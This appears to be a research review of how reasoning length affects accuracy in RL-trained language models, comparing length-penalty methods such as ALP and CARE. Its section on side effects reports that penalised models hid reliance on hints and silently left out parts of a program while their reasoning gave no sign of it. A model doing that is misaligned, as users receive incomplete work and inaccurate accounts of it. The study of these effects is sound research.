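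Outsiders can still measure the effects of effort settings, and more effort doesn't always help. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested six models on teamwork at their default and high settings. High effort raised five models' scores by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered that of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3.7. The largest problem was initiative, such as noticing a fault that nobody had been asked to fix. On 28 such tasks that Kimi could solve alone at both settings, it passed 52% of runs at the default setting and 27% at high effort. At high effort, it wrote 26% more tokens per run but made 54 tool calls, down from 89, so it read less of the shared workspace where the fault could be found.

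## How short reasoning can get before accuracy falls

Shortening responses lowered accuracy in some of the experiments so far and raised it in others. Both can happen to the same model if its accuracy peaks at an intermediate length. A length penalty then raises accuracy until responses shrink to that length, and lowers it if they get shorter still.

### Accuracy against length under one training setup

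Published methods for controlling length usually also differ in data, response limits and training time, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of length control. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) varied only the length control. They trained the distilled 1.5B DeepSeek-R1 model, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. Fewer than 10% of responses exceeded the 16,000-token limit at the start of training, so the limit itself probably did little to shorten responses.

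On the distilled model they compared five settings. Two had no length penalty and differed only in averaging, within each response as in GRPO or over all tokens as in DAPO. The other three were Arora and Zanette's penalty, DRPO, and the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), which gives response $i$ a reward of

$$r_i=c_i-\beta L_i\max\left(p,\frac1G\right)$$

where $p$ is the share of the group's answers that are right. A token costs 15 times as much on a question with 15 right answers out of 16 as on a question with one. On the two Qwen3 models, the researchers tested only ALP and token-level averaging.

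The researchers trained models with each penalty at several strengths and plotted accuracy against average length. The distilled model's accuracy peaked at an intermediate length on all four maths benchmarks, whichever penalty they used, and on two programming benchmarks. On AIME 2024, the best ALP version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000.

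The evidence from Qwen3-1.7B is weaker, because its unpenalised version did as well as the best penalised one, or slightly better. Both Qwen3 models showed a different pattern on AIME 2025, the hardest of the four maths tests, where accuracy kept rising with length, from 27.4% to 35.6% on the 1.7B model and from 13.3% to 21.5% on the 4B model, so any shortening would have reduced accuracy.

Shorter responses also give the model fewer tokens to learn from at each step. To account for this, Nohara and colleagues compared versions of the distilled model after equal computing time. The strongly penalised versions had taken more steps by then but still did worse. The paper appears to report one completed run per setting, so the exact position of each peak is uncertain.

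### What goes wrong on each side of the peak

To see why accuracy falls, Nohara and colleagues sampled 16 or 64 responses to each question and found the most common answer. They then measured how often that answer was right, and what share of responses gave some other answer. With ten responses to each of two questions, the results might look like this:

| Version | Question 1 | Question 2 | Right responses | Most common answer is right | Responses giving another answer |
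|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium length | 9 right | 3 right, 4 sharing one wrong answer | 60% | 1 of 2 questions | 35% |
| Long | 7 right | 4 right, 6 different wrong answers | 55% | 2 of 2 questions | 45% |

In most of their comparisons, Nohara and colleagues found that the long version's most common answer was right more often, even though its individual responses were right less often. Answers also varied when responses were too short, but this was because the model had not converged on any answer, and the most common one was often wrong.

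The best length therefore depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks once wants the medium version. A developer who samples many responses and takes a majority vote may prefer the long one, although short responses allow more votes for the same number of tokens.

The reason long responses scatter is less clear. Nohara and colleagues ruled out a tight test limit as the cause by raising it from 32,000 tokens to 64,000, which barely changed the share of responses that hit it. But this also means that most of those responses were far from finishing. A response stuck in a loop is wrong under any limit, so more looping could explain part of the decline.

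### Why right answers tend to be shorter

Wrong answers are often much longer than right ones, about three times as long in the MATH-500 results for a small distilled model. Hard questions lead to both longer answers and more errors, so this difference doesn't show that shortening answers would make them more accurate.

Suppose a model always writes 2,000 tokens on an easy question and gets it right 90% of the time. On a hard question, it always writes 12,000 tokens and is right 20% of the time. With ten attempts at each, the 11 right answers average about 3,800 tokens and the nine wrong ones about 10,900. The wrong answers are again almost three times as long, even though right and wrong answers to the same question are the same length. Limiting the model to 2,000 tokens could well reduce its accuracy on the hard question to zero.

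Comparing responses to the same question removes this problem. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten models, with 16 responses to each question. For most models, shorter responses were still more likely to be right, mainly on harder maths questions. Shrivastava and colleagues found the same on most AIME 2025 questions.

Even then, length may be a symptom of wrong turns rather than a cause of errors. A model that takes a wrong turn has to write more to recover, and it may still fail. Feng and colleagues found that the share of steps spent on abandoned approaches predicted errors better than length did. Choosing the response with the smallest share from a set of 64 raised AIME 2025 accuracy by 5 to 13 points. They call this causal evidence, but choosing among finished responses relies on the same correlation and doesn't show that abandoned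 approaches cause errors.

Their other experiment did change the reasoning. They took responses that had ended in a wrong answer, deleted an abandoned approach and everything after it, and let the model continue. Deleting the last abandoned approach raised DeepSeek-R1's chance of reaching the right answer from 9.7% to 23.8%. Because the researchers had picked failed responses, restarting from an earlier point was likely to help somewhat anyway. A better control would delete an equally long passage of ordinary reasoning.

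### Comparisons that separate length from difficulty

In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) sampled many responses from 25 models and paired short responses with ones at least 1.5 times as long that answered the same question using the same plan. A language model that couldn't see the numbers judged whether the plans matched. In Qwen3-4B's unpaired responses, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25. Among pairs with the same plan, the relationship almost disappeared.

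Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer response was 0.5 points less accurate than the shorter one on MATH-500, but for the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models it was 1.9 points more accurate. This matters because many of the length penalties were tested on those distilled models. The longer responses that did better tended to contain more checking, while restating or elaborating made no difference.

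This comparison leaves out responses that change plan, and extra length may help or hurt those the most. A cleaner experiment would pause a response at, say, 4,000 tokens, then make one copy answer immediately and let another continue. Both copies would share the same question and earlier reasoning, so neither the question's difficulty nor an earlier mistake could explain a difference in accuracy.

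In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), a side branch makes the model give an answer every 512 tokens while the original response continues undisturbed. The researchers look for responses that had a right answer within 2,048 tokens but ended with a wrong one. Judging whether continuing helps overall would also require counting the responses that went from wrong to right.

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, used early stopping to estimate how much of a correct response is unnecessary. They cut off 1,880 correct responses after each step and made the model answer. On average, between 61% and 93% of the steps came after the forced answer was first correct, depending on the model and benchmark. Even on the hardest MATH-500 questions, the figure was between 46% and 85%.

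These figures are closer to an upper limit than to a reduction that training could achieve. A single right answer at an early cut counts as a success even if the model would have changed its answer a step later, and finding that cut requires knowing the right answer. The model may also work out much of the solution without writing it down. When a different, non-reasoning model answered from the same partial responses, the redundant share fell to between 31% and 60%.

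Zhai and colleagues also argue that if a reward ignores length, no finite average stopping time is optimal, so overthinking is inevitable. Their argument holds only if further reasoning keeps improving accuracy, even slightly. In the experiments by Nohara and colleagues, accuracy often peaked and then fell. In those cases, a reward for correctness alone already favours stopping near the peak, but the models didn't learn to stop there.

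### How length grows with the size of a problem

No single reasoning length is best for every problem, because larger problems take more steps. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, using tasks whose size they could set exactly. They tested five distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on adding numbers, matching brackets, counting binary digits and searching lists, with 2 to 500 items per problem.

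The average length of right answers grew roughly as a power of the problem's size $n$:

$$\bar L_{\text{right}}\propto n^{a}$$

For finding an item at a given position in a list, $a$ was between 0.52 and 0.57. Doubling the list therefore multiplied the length by 1.43 to 1.48, and a list 50 times as long would need about eight or nine times as many tokens. A fixed token target that suits short lists would cut off many right answers on long ones.

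Accuracy fell roughly exponentially as problems grew. In the addition task, the characteristic problem size for this decay rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest. But the larger models' correct answers were not consistently shorter. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) argues that the best reasoning length falls as models become more capable. If so, the larger distilled models may be writing more than they need to, perhaps because their training didn't reward brevity. Laber and colleagues note that a problem may instead require a certain number of operations whichever model solves it.

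The measurements show the length of reasoning the models used, which may be well above the minimum needed. They also cover only correct answers, and all five models learned from the same teacher.

### CARE and the direction of the length reward

ALP and similar methods assume that harder questions need longer responses. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, found that length mattered mainly on questions a model got right between 25% and 75% of the time. On these questions, accuracy was highest when a response was about as long as the average correct response, or slightly shorter. Length had little effect on easier and harder questions, partly because accuracy has little room to vary when a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

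They also trained three Qwen3 models with a simple length penalty that cancelled out the reward for a correct answer at 6,144 tokens. The 1.7B model's responses collapsed after about 35 steps. The 4B model's responses shortened at first and then grew again, because its wrong answers became longer and more of them never reached a final answer. Only the 8B model stayed fairly stable.

Their method, Contrastive Accuracy Reward Estimation (CARE), sorts the 16 responses in a group by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. The reward is

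$$r_i=c_i+d\,\frac{L_i}{6{,}144}$$

where $d$ is −1 if the shorter half is more accurate, +1 if the longer half is, and 0 if they tie. If six of the shorter responses and three of the longer ones are right, a right answer of 1,500 tokens earns 0.76 and one of 4,500 earns 0.27. All-correct and all-wrong groups always tie, so CARE avoids the full-sized length advantages that GRPO's normalisation creates there.

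The direction is noisy, however. With eight right answers out of 16, the two halves would contain different numbers of right answers about 62% of the time even if length had no effect. When the total number of right answers is odd, the halves can't tie, so a single wrong answer out of 16 is enough to apply the full length term. Whether the term then favors long or short responses depends on which half contains the wrong answer. The term also applies to wrong answers, so when $d$ is +1, a wrong answer of 6,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.98, almost as much as a right answer of 100 tokens.

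He and colleagues checked the direction by recalculating it from eight of the 16 responses. When the full group showed a direction, the smaller sample matched it about three-quarters of the time. That probably overstates the reliability, since the eight responses were part of the group they were compared with. Weighting the length term by the size of the accuracy gap should have reduced the noise, but it gave slightly lower average accuracy and longer responses.

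The main results, averaged over four maths benchmarks, were:

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% / 11,586 | 52.7% / 11,078 | 52.9% / 11,200 |
| GRPO | 41.2% / 9,049 | 54.8% / 7,767 | 58.6% / 8,371 |
| ALP | 42.3% / 9,862 | 54.9% / 7,389 | 58.8% / 8,292 |
| CARE | 43.8% / 8,154 | 57.4% / 6,907 | 59.6% / 7,707 |

CARE had the best average accuracy and the shortest responses at every model size. The headline 37% reduction in length compares the 4B model with its untrained version, and GRPO with the same 6,144-token training limit achieved about four-fifths of that reduction. CARE's responses were 8% to 11% shorter than GRPO's.

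CARE's accuracy gains over GRPO also shrank when He and colleagues repeated the tests with three random seeds. Averaged over the four benchmarks, its lead was 1.7 points at 1.7B, 0.7 at 4B and 0.6 at 8B, compared with 2.6, 2.6 and 1.0 in the main results. CARE seems to shorten reasoning modestly with little or no loss of accuracy, which is still a good result for a method that needs no extra sampling.

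### What else a length penalty changes

A length penalty can change how a model reasons without changing its score on maths tests. In early 2026, researchers looking for such side effects trained Qwen3-4B on 2,400 maths problems with Arora and Zanette's penalty and compared it with a version trained without a penalty. They saw no clear loss of accuracy on AIME 2025, but they sampled only one response per question at each checkpoint, so they could easily have missed a loss of several points.

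One test added a hint, such as a professor's opinion, to multiple-choice questions. When the model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers had a language model judge whether the reasoning mentioned relying on the hint. The length penalty made this more common. About 59% of the increase remained after accounting for the shorter responses, so it can't be fully explained by the model writing more of the short responses it already produced. The researchers don't have a convincing explanation.

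Arora and Zanette reported that the penalty made reasoning less faithful. Most of the disagreement comes from how faithfulness was measured. They counted all responses that mentioned the hint, even those that then set it aside, and the position of the hint in the prompt also changed the results considerably.

But training with the penalty made the model less accurate at counting spelling mistakes in a text of 2,500 tokens. It originally checked every word and was right in 94 of 100 attempts, compared with 84 after training. In half of the failures after training, it checked whole paragraphs from the start instead of individual words. Instructing it to work step by step restored the word-by-word check.

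A more heavily penalised version often stopped copying out a long program once it had made the requested change, omitting later parts that needed no editing. When the researchers rearranged the program so that a later part did need editing, the model completed the task as well as before. Its reasoning gave no sign that it had decided to leave anything out.

The increase in admitted hints also appeared in two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so it is less likely to be a quirk of Qwen3-4B. The evidence on shortcuts comes from case studies of one small model on a few tasks. These show that a penalty on maths problems can change behaviour elsewhere, but not how often this happens or whether much larger models change in the same way.

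### What a fair comparison needs

If accuracy peaks at an intermediate length, a new method can beat an older one on both accuracy and length just because its settings put it nearer the peak. He and colleagues report results for ALP at a single penalty strength for each model. A stronger penalty might have matched CARE, since in the experiments by Nohara and colleagues the right strength of ALP gained five points on AIME 2024. Researchers should train each method at several strengths, compare accuracy at the same average length, and include a run with the same response limit and no penalty.

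Average length has to be measured over every response. When Nohara and colleagues tried to reproduce GFPO, which trains only on the shortest responses in each group, responses seemed to get shorter early in training, but their software was averaging only the ones GFPO kept. Across all responses, length eventually grew more than it did without GFPO. The share of responses that never finish is also worth reporting, since a few of them can both raise the average length and lower accuracy.

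Results for easy and hard questions need to be reported separately, because a length penalty that gains two points on MATH-500 and loses two on AIME 2025 leaves the average unchanged. An average over a single benchmark can also hide differences between problems. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* found no single best length for AIME and split the AIME problems into four groups.

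Repeating a test on one trained model measures only the random variation from sampling. When He and colleagues ran the test three times per model, Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO averaged 51.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 48.9% in their main results. Training runs can differ much more. Lee and colleagues trained twice with the same reward, and only one run collapsed. Several complete training runs per method are therefore needed to support a claimed gain of one or two points.

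Finally, the tests should include tasks unlike the training data. CARE was trained on maths problems and tested on four maths benchmarks. A short maths answer is either right or wrong, but a model asked to proofread a document or rewrite a program can save tokens by doing less of the work.
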